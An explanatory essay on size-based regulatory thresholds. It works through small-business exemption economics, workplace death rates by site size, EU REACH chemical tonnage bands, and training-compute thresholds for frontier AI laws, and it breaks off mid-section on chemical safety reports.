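# Size-based regulatory thresholds when size and risk diverge

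## What size thresholds measure and what they are meant to control

A size-based regulatory threshold makes a legal duty depend on the size of a firm, factory, transaction or product. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to employers with at least 15 staff. In the European Union, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they pose to society at large. Such thresholds are common in environmental, labour, consumer and financial law. Since 2023 governments have also written them for artificial intelligence, usually measuring size by the amount of computation used to train a model.

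*Does Size Matter?* (2004), a study by the legal scholar C. Steven Bradford of exemptions for small businesses in American law, cites a 1981 government survey which found that regulators most often measured size by number of employees, revenue, assets or market share. Some used bank deposits, energy consumption or number of shareholders. Legislators use these measures as proxies for the harm they want to control. If they set an employee threshold for chemical plants, for example, they want to limit pollution and hope that it rises and falls with the number of employees.

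### The measure, the harm and the line

Suppose a large chemical plant handles 10,000 tonnes a year of a mildly irritating substance, and a small plant handles 50 tonnes a year of a very toxic one. Suppose also that a tonne of the toxic substance does 10,000 times as much harm to the neighbours as a tonne of the irritant, and that both plants leak the same tiny fraction of what they handle. If a tonne of the irritant counts as one unit of potential harm, the large plant's potential harm is 10,000 units and the small plant's is 500,000.

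Suppose legislators want to limit neighbours' exposure to poison from industrial plants. Exposure is hard to measure, so they base the plants' duties on annual tonnage. Tonnage is then the *sorting variable*, the quantity that officials measure to decide which duties apply. The neighbours' exposure is the *risk variable*, the quantity that determines the harm the legislators want to prevent. A *threshold* is the value of the sorting variable at which duties begin or become stricter. For example, plants with an annual tonnage of at least 1,000 might have to report leaks, and those with at least 5,000 might also have to install filters. The plants between these two thresholds form a *tier*, a group with the same duties. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) uses "tiering" for the general practice of putting lighter requirements on smaller firms.

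This statute is *over-inclusive* because it covers a low-risk case, requiring the large plant to buy filters to hold back an irritant. It is also *under-inclusive* because it misses a high-risk case, placing no duties on the small plant, which could do fifty times as much harm.

Changing the threshold does not fix this. A threshold of 50 tonnes, low enough to cover the small plant, also covers the large one and every plant that handles more than 50 tonnes of something harmless. Raising the threshold enough to exempt the large plant exempts the small one too. As long as duties depend only on tonnage, the small plant can never have a stricter duty than the large one. The legislators can trade one kind of error for the other, or they can use information besides tonnage.

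Tonnage may still be a useful measure. If nearly all plants handle substances of similar toxicity, ranking them by tonnage is about right, and the pair above is an exception. The usefulness of tonnage in a given industry depends on how often such pairs occur and how bad the missed cases are.

### Why legislators sort by size

The most obvious reason to base a threshold on size is that size is easy to observe. A firm already counts its staff for the payroll and its revenue for the tax office, and it can tell from those numbers whether a rule applies to it. Bradford describes how a regulator might choose such a measure. The ideal exemption from a pollution rule would depend on how much pollutant each firm discharges. If that is hard to measure, but discharge correlates closely with manufacturing output, and output with sales, then a sales threshold will exempt nearly the same firms at lower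 cost. The argument is sound when both correlations hold, but the first fails for a firm with unusually dirty production, and the second for a firm with unusually expensive products.

Compliance also has fixed costs. A smokestack scrubber costs about the same to install whether the factory is busy or half idle. Someone has to read the regulation, work out whether it applies, design a form and train the staff to fill it in, and Bradford points out that most of this work is the same for five new employees as for five hundred. A firm with a small output therefore has a higher compliance cost per unit. Bradford reports an estimate by the economists Crain and Hopkins that federal regulation in 2000 cost firms with fewer than twenty staff $6,975 per employee, 60% more than it cost larger firms.

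More recently, researchers writing in Fortune (2024) found that firms with around 500 employees spend about 47% more per employee on compliance than small firms do, and 18% more than large ones. If only fixed costs mattered, the smallest firms would spend the most per employee. The likely explanation is that many rules already exempt small firms, so the figures compare businesses with different duties. Bradford had raised the same problem with the older studies. The new figures therefore don't refute the fixed-cost argument, but they make it harder to say how large the burden would be if every firm faced the same rule. Economic models of exemption, including Bradford's, compare that burden with the benefit of covering the firm.

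Size thresholds can also save the regulator a lot of work, because in many industries a few large firms produce most of the output. If ten plants handle 10,000 tonnes each and five hundred handle 50 tonnes each, a threshold of 1,000 tonnes cuts the number of plants to inspect from 510 to ten, while still covering 80% of the tonnage. Bradford argues that the benefit of a regulation grows with the amount of the conduct it regulates, so a rule that reaches 80% of the conduct should bring about 80% of the benefit. This reasoning assumes that one tonne is about as harmful as another.

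The remaining reason is political. Lighter rules for small businesses have broad public support, and some of the scholars Bradford cites think small firms have real influence with legislators, though at least one disagrees. This motive is unrelated to the harm a firm can cause, so a threshold set by lobbying will match the risk only by chance.

### The Regulatory Flexibility Act

In the United States, Congress made concern for small firms a general duty of federal agencies through the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. According to the text of the *Regulatory Flexibility Act* published by the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, Congress found that uniform rules had often placed disproportionate burdens on small businesses, small non-profit organisations and small local governments, which may not have caused the problems behind the rules. The Act's stated purpose is for agencies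 to fit their requirements "to the scale" of those they regulate.

The duty is procedural. An agency that proposes a rule must publish an analysis that estimates, where feasible, how many small entities the rule will reach and describes what they will have to do. The agency must also discuss alternatives that would reduce the burden on small entities while still achieving the underlying statute's aims: different reporting duties or timetables, simpler requirements, standards that specify a result but not a method, or an exemption from all or part of the rule. It can skip the analysis if its head certifies, with a published factual basis, that the rule will not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities. The Act encourages tiering, but ACUS's *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, stresses that the Act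 mandates no particular outcome.

The Act requires the analysis to cover the number of small entities, their paperwork, the skills they will need and any overlapping federal rules, but not how much of the harm they cause. That omission matters to a legislator worried about the small toxic plant. Congress's finding that small entities may not have caused the problem is a reasonable guess about many problems, but an agency can complete the analysis without checking it. The safeguard against a bad exemption is the condition that alternatives must still serve the statute's aims, and its strength depends on how seriously the agency takes it.

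### Training compute as a measure of size

For AI models, the favoured measure is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which measure total work rather than speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). California's total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a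 note by the law firm Orrick.

Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute thresholds resemble the reasons for using size thresholds at chemical plants. Developers can calculate compute easily and estimate it before training begins. The companies that rent out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for 10^26 operations costs about $70 million at 2024 prices, compared with $7 million for 10^25. However, compute is only indirectly related to risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to make the model more capable, which tends to increase risk. Because each of these links is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it mainly to pick out the models that deserve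 a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also from 2024, similarly advises against letting a compute figure decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Each law defines that group by its own thresholds. California's governor signed its act, SB 53, in September 2025, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) still lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices the state faces as it puts the act into practice.

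### How size and risk come apart

Size and risk can diverge in three ways, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

*Harm per unit differs between firms.* This is true of the two chemical plants, and a few such exceptions can make a threshold ineffective. Suppose that in the industry of 510 plants, ten of the 500 small plants handle the very toxic substance and every other plant handles the irritant. The 1,000-tonne threshold still covers 80% of the tonnage, but it now covers only about 2% of the potential harm.

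Scholars disagree about whether small or large firms usually do more than their share of harm. Richard Pierce, a law professor whose view Bradford sets out, holds that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation exists to prevent, and would do so even if no rule exempted them. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, blamed large corporations for more than their share of pollution, unsafe products and discrimination. Some evidence supports Pierce's conclusion. Becker and Henderson, whom Bradford also cites, found that American air-quality rules had encouraged the growth of small, relatively dirty plants that the rules did not cover. But the exemption helped to produce those plants, so the finding can't settle whether small firms are inherently dirtier. I doubt the question has a general answer.

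In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future (*California SB 53 September 2025*, ETO AGORA's archive copy of the act, 2025).

*The relation between size and harm changes over time.* Toxicologists may discover that a chemical thought to be a mild irritant causes cancer, so a plant holding the same tonnage poses more risk than regulators assumed. In AI the relation changes faster, and for two reasons that call for opposite adjustments. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a dangerous model that would once have been above a fixed threshold can later fall below it, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper chips let smaller developers cross the same threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and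 Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning, which would cut the cost of a $70 million run to about $17.5 million in a little over four years. Heim and Koessler conclude that the right direction of adjustment is not obvious, which makes an automatic formula hard to write.

Firms change their size in response to thresholds. If a rule applies from 1,000 tonnes, the owner of a plant that handles 1,050 has a good reason to cut to 990. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* (2025) cites research showing that American public companies cluster around the market values at which stricter rules begin, and that the distribution of firm sizes in Italy and France has breaks at labour-law thresholds. The Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business*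 warns that tiered rules can discourage small firms from growing.

How such behaviour affects risk depends on how the firm gets below the threshold. An owner who cuts production from 1,050 tonnes to 990 avoids the duties but also handles 60 tonnes less. An owner who splits the plant between two companies of 525 tonnes each avoids the duties too, but the neighbours are exposed to the same air pollution as before.

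## Deciding whether small firms should carry lighter duties

Fixed compliance costs are the main economic reason to treat small firms more gently, and the argument takes only a little algebra. Suppose a firm makes q units of output a year. A regulation prevents harm worth b dollars for each unit, and complying costs the firm F dollars a year however much it makes, plus c dollars per unit. The benefit of regulating this firm is bq and the cost is F + cq, so regulation pays when

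q > F/(b − c).

The right-hand side is the break-even size. The regulation costs more than the harm it prevents at firms below that size. If b is no larger than c, no firm is big enough for the regulation's benefits to cover its costs.

If the fixed cost (F) is $100,000, the cost per unit (c) is $2 and the benefit per unit (b) is $12, each unit yields a net benefit of $10, so the break-even size is 10,000 units. For a more dangerous product with a benefit of $102 per unit, the net benefit is $100 per unit and the break-even size is 1,000 units.

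Suppose legislators have the milder product in mind and set a single threshold at 10,000 units for everyone. A firm that makes 5,000 units of the dangerous product is exempt. Regulating it would have prevented $510,000 of harm at a cost of $110,000, so the exemption loses $400,000 a year in net benefits. A firm that makes 20,000 units of a nearly harmless product, with b = $4, has to spend $140,000 to prevent $80,000 of harm, which wastes $60,000 a year. As with the two chemical plants, moving the threshold cannot correct both mistakes.

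Wrongly covering a firm wastes at most its compliance cost, here $140,000, while the loss from wrongly exempting one grows with b and has no upper limit. A regulator who doesn't know b, and thinks it might be very large for some small firms, therefore has a reason to set the threshold below the average firm's break-even size.

### The case for exemption

Brock and Evans built an early economic model of tiering. In their model, regulators tax firms to discourage harm, collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money, and some firms have better managers than others. They showed that when compliance has economies of scale, tiered rules can be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, making some people better off and nobody worse off, but only in certain circumstances. They also recognised, in a passage Bradford quotes, that tiering "preserves inefficient small businesses whose operation decreases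 social welfare".

Bradford derives the break-even formula above and concludes from it that some exemption for small firms is efficient if a regulation is worthwhile overall and has any fixed cost. This holds whatever the exact relation between size and harm. A firm that makes almost nothing can do almost no harm, so regulating it brings almost no benefit, but it still has to read the rule and buy the equipment, which costs about F. Below some size, the cost therefore exceeds the benefit.

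The right size for the exemption depends on F, the fixed cost of compliance, which is easy to overstate. Small firms can sometimes share a fixed cost. Bradford mentions standardised pension plans, which advisers sell to many small employers for less than the price of a plan designed for one. F should also include only the cost that the new rule adds. For example, a firm that already trains its hiring staff to comply with one anti-discrimination law may be able to cover a second law in the same course.

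Exemptions have their own costs, because regulators have to police who qualifies, firms have to work out whether they do, and some firms will distort their business to stay exempt. Suppose these costs come to T dollars for each exempt firm. Exempting a firm is then worthwhile only if regulating it would cause a net loss of more than T, which lowers the cut-off to (F − T)/(b − c). With T = $20,000, the cut-off in the first example falls from 10,000 units to 8,000. If T reaches $100,000, no firm should be exempt. After considering such costs, Bradford concludes that a particular exemption may or may not be efficient.

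Legislators can also impose a lighter duty on firms exempt from the full one. Bradford points out that every tier has its own costs and benefits, and therefore its own break-even size. Suppose a lighter duty costs $10,000 a year plus $1 per unit and prevents $6 of harm per unit. It breaks even at 2,000 units, so it is worth imposing on many firms that are too small for the full duty. At 10,000 units, the full duty only breaks even, while the lighter one yields a net benefit of $40,000. The full duty yields less than the lighter one until 18,000 units, where both yield $80,000. A legislator who adds a worthwhile lower tier should therefore raise the threshold for the full duty.

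### Pierce's objection

If Pierce is right that small businesses do more than their share of harm, b is larger for small firms. Pierce also argues, in a 1998 article that Bradford answers, that a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs and otherwise should apply to nobody. This test leaves no room for exemptions.

Bradford replies that even a good rule can be improved by exempting the firms for which its costs exceed its benefits. The reply to the claim about harm is that a firm of almost no size does almost no harm, even if b is larger for small firms. Bradford suggests representing Pierce's view with a benefit that grows with the square root of size. If the benefit is $5,040 times the square root of q, for example, the harm prevented averages $252 a unit at a firm making 400 units and about $50 a unit at a firm making 10,000. With the same F and c as before, the benefit of regulation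 first covers its cost at 400 units, so there is still an exemption, though a tiny one.

Bradford's reply therefore supports having some exemption but doesn't establish that one of practical size is justified. A legislator who wants to exempt firms below 10,000 units needs evidence that b is modest for those firms, which can't be derived from the algebra.

Both sides can be right about the same industry, as in dry cleaning. *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes dry cleaners as a common source of toxic pollutants and suggests that four or five national companies might be better for the environment than tens of thousands of small shops. But Bradford cites a study that found economies of scale in complying with the federal rule on perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, mainly in engineering and record-keeping. The small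 shops may have both a high F and a high b, so deciding whether to exempt them requires measuring both.

### How firms respond to an exemption

The break-even formula assumes that each firm's output is fixed. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, lets firms choose how much to produce and whether to operate at all, and some conclusions that seem obvious from the formula no longer hold.

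Firms in Kaplow's model differ in productivity. The government can observe their output but not their productivity, whereas Brock and Evans assumed it could observe both. The government regulates only firms whose output exceeds a threshold. As above, regulation imposes a fixed cost and a cost per unit. It reduces harm but doesn't eliminate it. In a numerical example, an unregulated unit does $30 of harm and a regulated one does $18, so b is still $12. F is still $100,000, c is still $2, and firms that make up to 10,000 units are exempt.

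The most productive firms make more than 10,000 units and comply with the regulation. The least productive make fewer than 10,000, as they would without it. Firms in between would otherwise make more than 10,000 units, but stop at 10,000 to avoid the cost of complying.

Compared with a rule that covers everyone, the exemption shifts harmful output to exempt firms. Some firms that would have produced more and complied shrink to 10,000 units and don't comply. Others that would have complied but produced less, because the $2 cost makes each extra unit less profitable, now expand without complying. Firms that would have closed because they could not pay the fixed cost stay in business. All the output of these firms does $30 of harm per unit. A regulator who estimates the harm from small firms before writing the exemption will therefore underestimate the harm from exempt firms afterwards.

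*The incentive to shrink can be too weak or too strong.* Suppose a firm makes 20,000 units and complies. Shrinking to 10,000 units would save it $140,000 in compliance costs but lose it $150,000 in profit, so the owner stays large. Shrinking would also cut the harm to neighbours from 20,000 × $18 = $360,000 to 10,000 × $30 = $300,000. Society as a whole would be $50,000 better off if the firm shrank, but the incentive is too weak because the owner has no reason to count the neighbours' $60,000 gain.

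For a firm that makes 12,000 units, shrinking to the 10,000-unit threshold increases the harm from $216,000 to $300,000. The incentive to shrink is too strong, because an owner who can gain $10,000 by shrinking will do it even though it adds $84,000 in harm to the neighbours. With these numbers, shrinking to the threshold reduces harm only if the firm would otherwise have made more than about 16,700 units. The usual complaint that thresholds encourage firms to stay small is therefore incomplete, because making fewer units can be worth something if each unit does harm even under regulation. Kaplow finds that a threshold can be the best available policy even when every large firm shrinks to avoid it and no firm is regulated.

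*Higher compliance costs need not justify a higher threshold.* Suppose the regulator raises the threshold slightly. The firms that now decide to shrink were almost indifferent before, so their savings in compliance costs are offset by lost profit, leaving only the change in harm. Firms already at the threshold also expand a little, which adds to their profits but does another $30 of harm per unit. Compliance costs do not appear directly in either effect.

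Fixed compliance costs (F) affect the best threshold indirectly, because they determine which firms are nearly indifferent between complying and shrinking to the threshold to stay exempt. When F is higher, those firms are larger, so their output falls further when they shrink, which favours a higher threshold. But a higher F also changes how many firms are nearly indifferent and how many are already at the threshold. These changes can favour either a higher or a lower threshold, so Kaplow finds no general rule.

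*The best exemption can be zero, however high the compliance costs.* This appears to contradict Bradford's proof. Suppose a workshop makes 500 units a year at a profit of $5 each. Complying would cost it $101,000, and by the break-even formula it is far too small for regulation to be worthwhile. But if the rule covered it, the workshop would close rather than comply. The owner would lose $2,500 a year, and the neighbours would be spared $15,000 of harm. Doubling the fixed compliance cost, F, would change neither amount, because the workshop would never pay it.

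Bradford's proof assumes that regulating a tiny firm costs close to F, so it fails if the firm can close for less. Elsewhere in the article, Bradford recognises that the relevant cost is that of the firm's cheapest response, which may be to close or merge. In one of Bradford's examples, complying costs each of five small firms 100 and brings a benefit of only 90 at each, which seems to justify an exemption. But the five could merge for 50 and then comply as a single firm for 350, so regulation would cost 400 in total and bring a benefit of 450.

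Closing the workshop is a good result only if its output does more harm than it is worth. Kaplow assumes the product's price stays constant, and sets aside competition policy and the trouble small firms may have raising capital. Any of these could be a reason to keep the workshop open. The argument is strongest for a harmful product that customers can easily buy elsewhere.

Taxes could in principle sort firms better than a threshold. Kaplow shows that if firms paid a tax of $30 on each unregulated unit and $18 on each regulated one, the government could let them choose whether to be regulated. At a given output, a firm would volunteer when its total tax saving, at $12 per unit, exceeded its compliance cost. This happens above 10,000 units, which is the break-even size. Makers of the dangerous product, whose tax saving would be $102 per unit, would volunteer from 1,000 units. But the government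 would have to know the harm per unit of each product to set the taxes, and governments seldom use such taxes.

### The missing middle

Many developing countries have a large number of small firms, a few large ones and not much in between. Economists call this the missing middle, and some have blamed it on taxes and regulations that governments enforce only against large firms. *Tax policy and the missing middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) shows that a well-designed tax system could produce the same pattern.

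In a model by Dharmapala and colleagues, the government pays a fixed administrative cost for every firm from which it collects tax. It can save money by exempting firms below a cut-off, but some mid-sized firms then reduce their output to the cut-off, which is inefficient, and no firm produces in a range just above it. The exemption is still the best policy if the administrative saving is large enough. Such savings are plausible because tax revenue in many countries comes from very few firms. In Kenya, according to figures they cite, 0.4% of business taxpayers pay 61% of the revenue.

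A gap in the distribution of firm sizes does not prove that a threshold is a mistake. Dharmapala and colleagues stress that the result is theoretical, and it does not show that any actual gap comes from a good policy. It also applies only partly to regulation, because a government can raise the tax that small firms don't pay from other sources, but people still breathe the pollution that small firms have no duty to control.

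### Measured harm by size

Workplace death rates provide some direct evidence on harm per unit, with one worker as the unit. *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* (Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calculated these rates by the size of the work site and, separately, by the size of the firm that owned it. It used 17,481 deaths from accident investigations between 1992 and 2001 by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. The sample excluded assaults and highway crashes. The table gives the rates for manufacturing.

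| Workers in the whole firm | Deaths per 100,000 workers at the firm's sites with 1–19 workers | Deaths per 100,000 workers where the whole firm is one site |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 20–49 | 21.7 | 2.3 |
| 50–99 | 24.3 | 2.5 |
| 100–249 | 22.7 | 2.4 |
| 250–499 | 14.5 | 2.8 |
| 500–999 | 21.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 or more | 8.2 | 1.1 |

Within the same firm, small sites are much more dangerous than large ones, but small independent firms are not especially dangerous. Among single-site firms, the death rate hardly changes between the smallest firms and those with several hundred workers, and only the very largest are clearly safer. The highest death rates are at small sites that belong to mid-sized firms. Mendeloff and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that having the owner on the premises may make single-site firms safer. This evidence supports Pierce's claim about small sites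 but mostly contradicts the claim about small firms.

According to the research organisation RAND, OSHA exempts workplaces with fewer than 11 workers from its regular programmed inspections. This treats a ten-person independent workshop and a ten-person branch of a 200-person manufacturer alike, although the death rate in the branch's class is nearly seven times as high. Legislators could separate the two by basing the threshold on the size of the firm instead of the workplace.

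The study does not show how much of the danger comes from the exemption. Mendeloff and colleagues found that most deaths at sites of every size involved serious violations of safety rules, and they attribute most of the difference in death rates to worse compliance at small sites. Rare inspections could be part of the reason. But more inspections would be expensive, because inspecting five sites with 20 workers each takes much longer than inspecting one site with 100. F should include the regulator's fixed costs too.

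The evidence on pollution costs is harder to interpret. In *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013) analysed 321,526 annual records of American manufacturing plants between 1974 and 2005. After controlling for industry, state and year, they found that larger plants spent more on pollution control per dollar of output than smaller ones, as did larger firms. This appears to contradict the fixed-cost argument.

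Among plants with fewer than 50 workers, 51% reported no spending on pollution control, compared with 5% of plants with 1,000 or more. These figures have the same weakness as the general estimates of cost per employee, since some small plants may spend nothing because the law exempts them or inspectors never come. Becker and colleagues mention another study, on air pollution, that found some evidence of lower average costs for plants that clean up more.

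Becker and colleagues' review of earlier work casts doubt on a well-known estimate by Crain and Hopkins, which Bradford used. Crain and Hopkins measured firm size by employment when they looked at environmental costs. Becker and colleagues report the economist Winston Harrington's criticism that Crain and Hopkins ignored their own result using sales, which pointed the other way. A regulator who needs F for a new rule should estimate it for that rule rather than use a general figure for the burden on small business.

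Kaplow cites other evidence that supports Pierce, including research on the importance of pollution from small Chinese manufacturers, which had faced less intensive regulation, and China's decision in 2015 to close small businesses that contributed a vastly disproportionate amount of water pollution. Small firms also have less to lose from a lawsuit, because a firm with few assets cannot pay for a large accident. Ringleb and Wiggins, whom Kaplow also cites, found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries where firms could be liable for harm. Fear of liability may therefore restrain small firms least, yet legislators often exempt them from regulation.

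An exemption is much easier to justify in California's carbon market, which exempts firms that emit less than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, found that between 2008 and 2021 about four in ten firms were below this line and produced only about 1% of the emissions. A tonne does the same damage to the climate whichever firm emits it, so a firm below the line can't pose a large hidden risk the way the small toxic plant did.

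Even this exemption seems to lead some firms to keep their emissions just below the threshold. Oumarou estimates with an economic model that ending the exemption would raise productivity by 0.2% for the same total emissions, because production would move to more productive firms. The basic model treats the government's monitoring costs as negligible, but the cost of monitoring so many small emitters could offset some of that gain.

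## Choosing what to sort by: tonnage in European chemicals law

Every tonne in California's carbon market does the same damage, but a tonne of an industrial chemical can be almost harmless or very dangerous. The European Union still decides mainly by tonnage how much firms must find out about a chemical. Under REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which the EU adopted in 2006, a firm that makes or imports at least 1 tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its properties.

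The data requirements under REACH increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and each tier, or tonnage band, adds tests to those of the band below. These quantities apply to each manufacturer or importer separately, according to the registration rules in REACH Online's *Title II*. The table gives the main health tests as they stood in 2023.

| Tonnes a year per firm | Main health tests added | What the tests can reveal |
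|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | None | Nothing |
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye damage, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, one large oral dose | Immediate injury, first signs of genetic damage |
| 10 to 100 | 28 days of repeated doses, screening for effects on reproduction | First signs of harm from repeated exposure |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90 days of repeated doses, effects on the unborn in one species, a reproduction study in some cases | Harm from months of exposure, some harm to fertility and development |
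| 1,000 or more | A longer reproduction study, effects on the unborn in a second species, a long-term or cancer study in some cases | Harm from years of exposure, cancer |

Firms can sometimes skip tests on these lists. For example, a firm may leave out the 28-day study if people have little contact with the substance (Rudén and Hansson, 2009, *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*). In the two highest bands, the firm proposes which of the additional tests to run and the authorities decide case by case.

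### What tonnage stands in for

Legislators sorted by tonnage for two reasons. The more of a substance firms sell, the more people are likely to come into contact with it, and in larger amounts. Tonnage also indicates how much testing a product's sales can pay for, since a test costs the same however much is sold.

The second reason is industry's main argument against asking for more data, and it is a strong one. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) puts the price of one study, on how a substance builds up in aquatic animals, at €62,150. A firm that sells 1,000 tonnes a year could recover this in a year by charging 6 cents more per kilogram, but a firm that sells 2 tonnes would have to charge €31 more. The second firm might instead stop selling the substance, even if it is safe and customers have no good alternative.

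However, tonnage is no guide to how a substance is used or how toxic it is. A factory might use 500 tonnes of a solvent in sealed equipment, while a glue maker puts 5 tonnes of another solvent into tubes that people open at home. The glue could easily expose more people to solvent than the factory does.

Tonnage per firm is also an imperfect measure of total exposure. If ten importers each bring in 9 tonnes of the same substance, 90 tonnes enter the EU, but every importer stays in the lowest band. According to the Commission's review, by the end of 2019 firms had registered 9,264 substances at 1 to 10 tonnes with all the data that band requires. For 3,520 of these, or 38%, at least one registration was above 10 tonnes, so the smaller firms' own tonnage understated the amount in circulation. In those cases the larger firm has to supply the extra data, so the gap in knowledge is worst when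 a market has many small importers and no large one.

A firm that registers a low tonnage also isn't necessarily small. The Commission looked at 929 companies that had registered the most worrying substances, such as known carcinogens, at 1 to 10 tonnes. It found that 766 were large and 84 were small or very small. A large company can afford a test that a small one can't, though it may still drop a product that would never earn back the cost. Tonnage is therefore a better guide to whether a product can cover the cost of testing than to whether the firm can afford it.

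### How much the lower bands leave unknown

In 2023 toxicologists measured the gaps that these bands leave. For each band, they judged whether the required tests would give full, some or no evidence on eight health concerns, including skin damage, allergy, cancer and harm to fertility or the unborn child. They combined these judgements with ECHA's count of registered substances in each band.

The lowest band held 4,901 substances, 39% of the total. For these, REACH requires full evidence only on skin and eye irritation and skin allergy. The highest band, where the tests cover all eight concerns, held 2,335 substances, or 19%. For the other 81%, REACH does not require full evidence on long-term exposure, cancer or reproduction.

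These figures show what the rules require, and missing data is not proof of harm. Firms must submit any relevant information they already have, so the authorities may know more about a substance than its band requires. A substance that a few workers handle in sealed equipment may not need a cancer study. But a substance in the highest band may have had fewer tests than the list suggests, because its makers obtained waivers. To find substances that have been tested too little for their use, someone would have to look at how people use each one. The toxicologists recommended doing this, and using cheaper methods such as cell tests and computer models to pick out the worrying substances in the lowest band.

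Rudén and Hansson had reached a similar conclusion fourteen years earlier. They compared the data that REACH requires with the data officials need to classify a substance as hazardous, a classification that determines the warnings on its label. Below 100 tonnes a year, the required tests usually don't give officials enough data to classify a substance as harmful to reproduction, and below 1,000 tonnes they don't give enough to classify it as a carcinogen. A firm could therefore sell 900 tonnes a year of an undiscovered carcinogen without a cancer warning and still comply with the testing rules. Rudén and Hansson also criticised the exclusion of substances below 1 tonne, which they saw as a compromise to make the law easier to introduce.

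They proposed six improvements. The most important for the tonnage bands was to require from 1 tonne roughly what REACH requires from 10. They also wanted clear criteria for skipping tests, cheaper new tests that use fewer animals, faster replacement of high-risk substances, and control of chemicals inside finished goods. Their last proposal was to report missing data systematically and take it into account when managing risk. This would cost little and help stop people from reading an empty entry as a finding of no hazard.

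Lowering the 10-tonne threshold to 1 tonne would be expensive. The Commission counted 5,744 substances that firms had registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes by the end of 2019, somewhat more than the 4,901 in the later data. If the extra tests cost €50,000 per substance, testing them all would cost €287 million. If one substance in twenty turned out to be seriously hazardous, finding each one would cost €1 million. That might be worth paying to find a carcinogen in a household product, but much of the money would go on testing harmless substances. A regulator who could guess which substances were dangerous could find far more of them for the same money.

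### Annex III: adding hazard and use

REACH already makes such a guess within the lowest band. Under the criteria in REACH Online's *Annex III*, a firm must supply the band's full data in either of two cases:

- The substance is likely to cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, or it is likely to persist in the environment and build up in living things.
- The substance is likely to have any recognised health or environmental hazard, and its use is widespread or diffuse, particularly in consumer products.

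If neither applies, the firm needs to submit only physical and chemical data, such as the melting point, and any other data it already has. Only substances that were on the EU market before REACH qualify for this relief, according to REACH Online's *Annex VII*.

The predictions come from existing evidence or from computer models that estimate toxicity from a molecule's structure. In 2009 Rudén and Hansson complained that nobody had settled which models would count, so firms might test all or none of the older low-tonnage substances. ECHA later published an inventory of substances that probably need full data, and explained the procedure in *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017).

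ECHA's examples show how the two criteria work together. A substance in a hobby glue reaches consumers, but if nothing suggests that it is hazardous, the firm can submit the reduced data. A substance in another consumer article needs full data because experience with it, or with a similar substance, suggests a hazard. A firm can also overturn a prediction. In one example, the inventory lists a substance as a possible carcinogen, but the firm has data showing that it isn't one. The firm can submit the reduced data because the substance also has no widespread use and no other worrying properties.

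Annex III improves on tonnage alone, but it has two weaknesses. First, it can treat an unstudied substance the same as a safe one, because neither may show signs of hazard. Computer models reduce this problem to the extent that they are accurate for unfamiliar molecules. Second, Annex III can only decide whether a firm must do the lowest band's tests. A suspected carcinogen sold at 5 tonnes a year gets a bacterial mutation test, which may lead to further genetic tests, but the cancer study is still among the highest band's tests.

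Firms have made little use of the relief. Of the 9,520 substances registered at 1 to 10 tonnes by the end of 2019, only 256 had only physical and chemical data. The other 97% did not necessarily look dangerous. Many may have been too new to qualify, and ECHA's guide indicates that firms could avoid the registration fee by submitting full data.

### Safety reports for known hazards

The Commission's review examined a different correction, for substances already known to be dangerous. Anyone who supplies 10 tonnes or more of a hazardous substance a year must write a chemical safety report, which describes how people are exposed in each use and how to protect them. The Commission asked whether suppliers of 1 to 10 tonnes should also have to write one if the substance is a carcinogen, a mutagen (which damages genes) or a reproductive toxicant, known together as CMR substances.

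Most cases would need no new toxicity tests, so the cost would be modest. The review found 294 such substances and estimated an average cost of just under €17,000 each, with a median of about €12,000 and a few cases far higher. The total came to about €5 million. Suppliers would pay 64% of it, and the businesses that use the substances would pay the rest.

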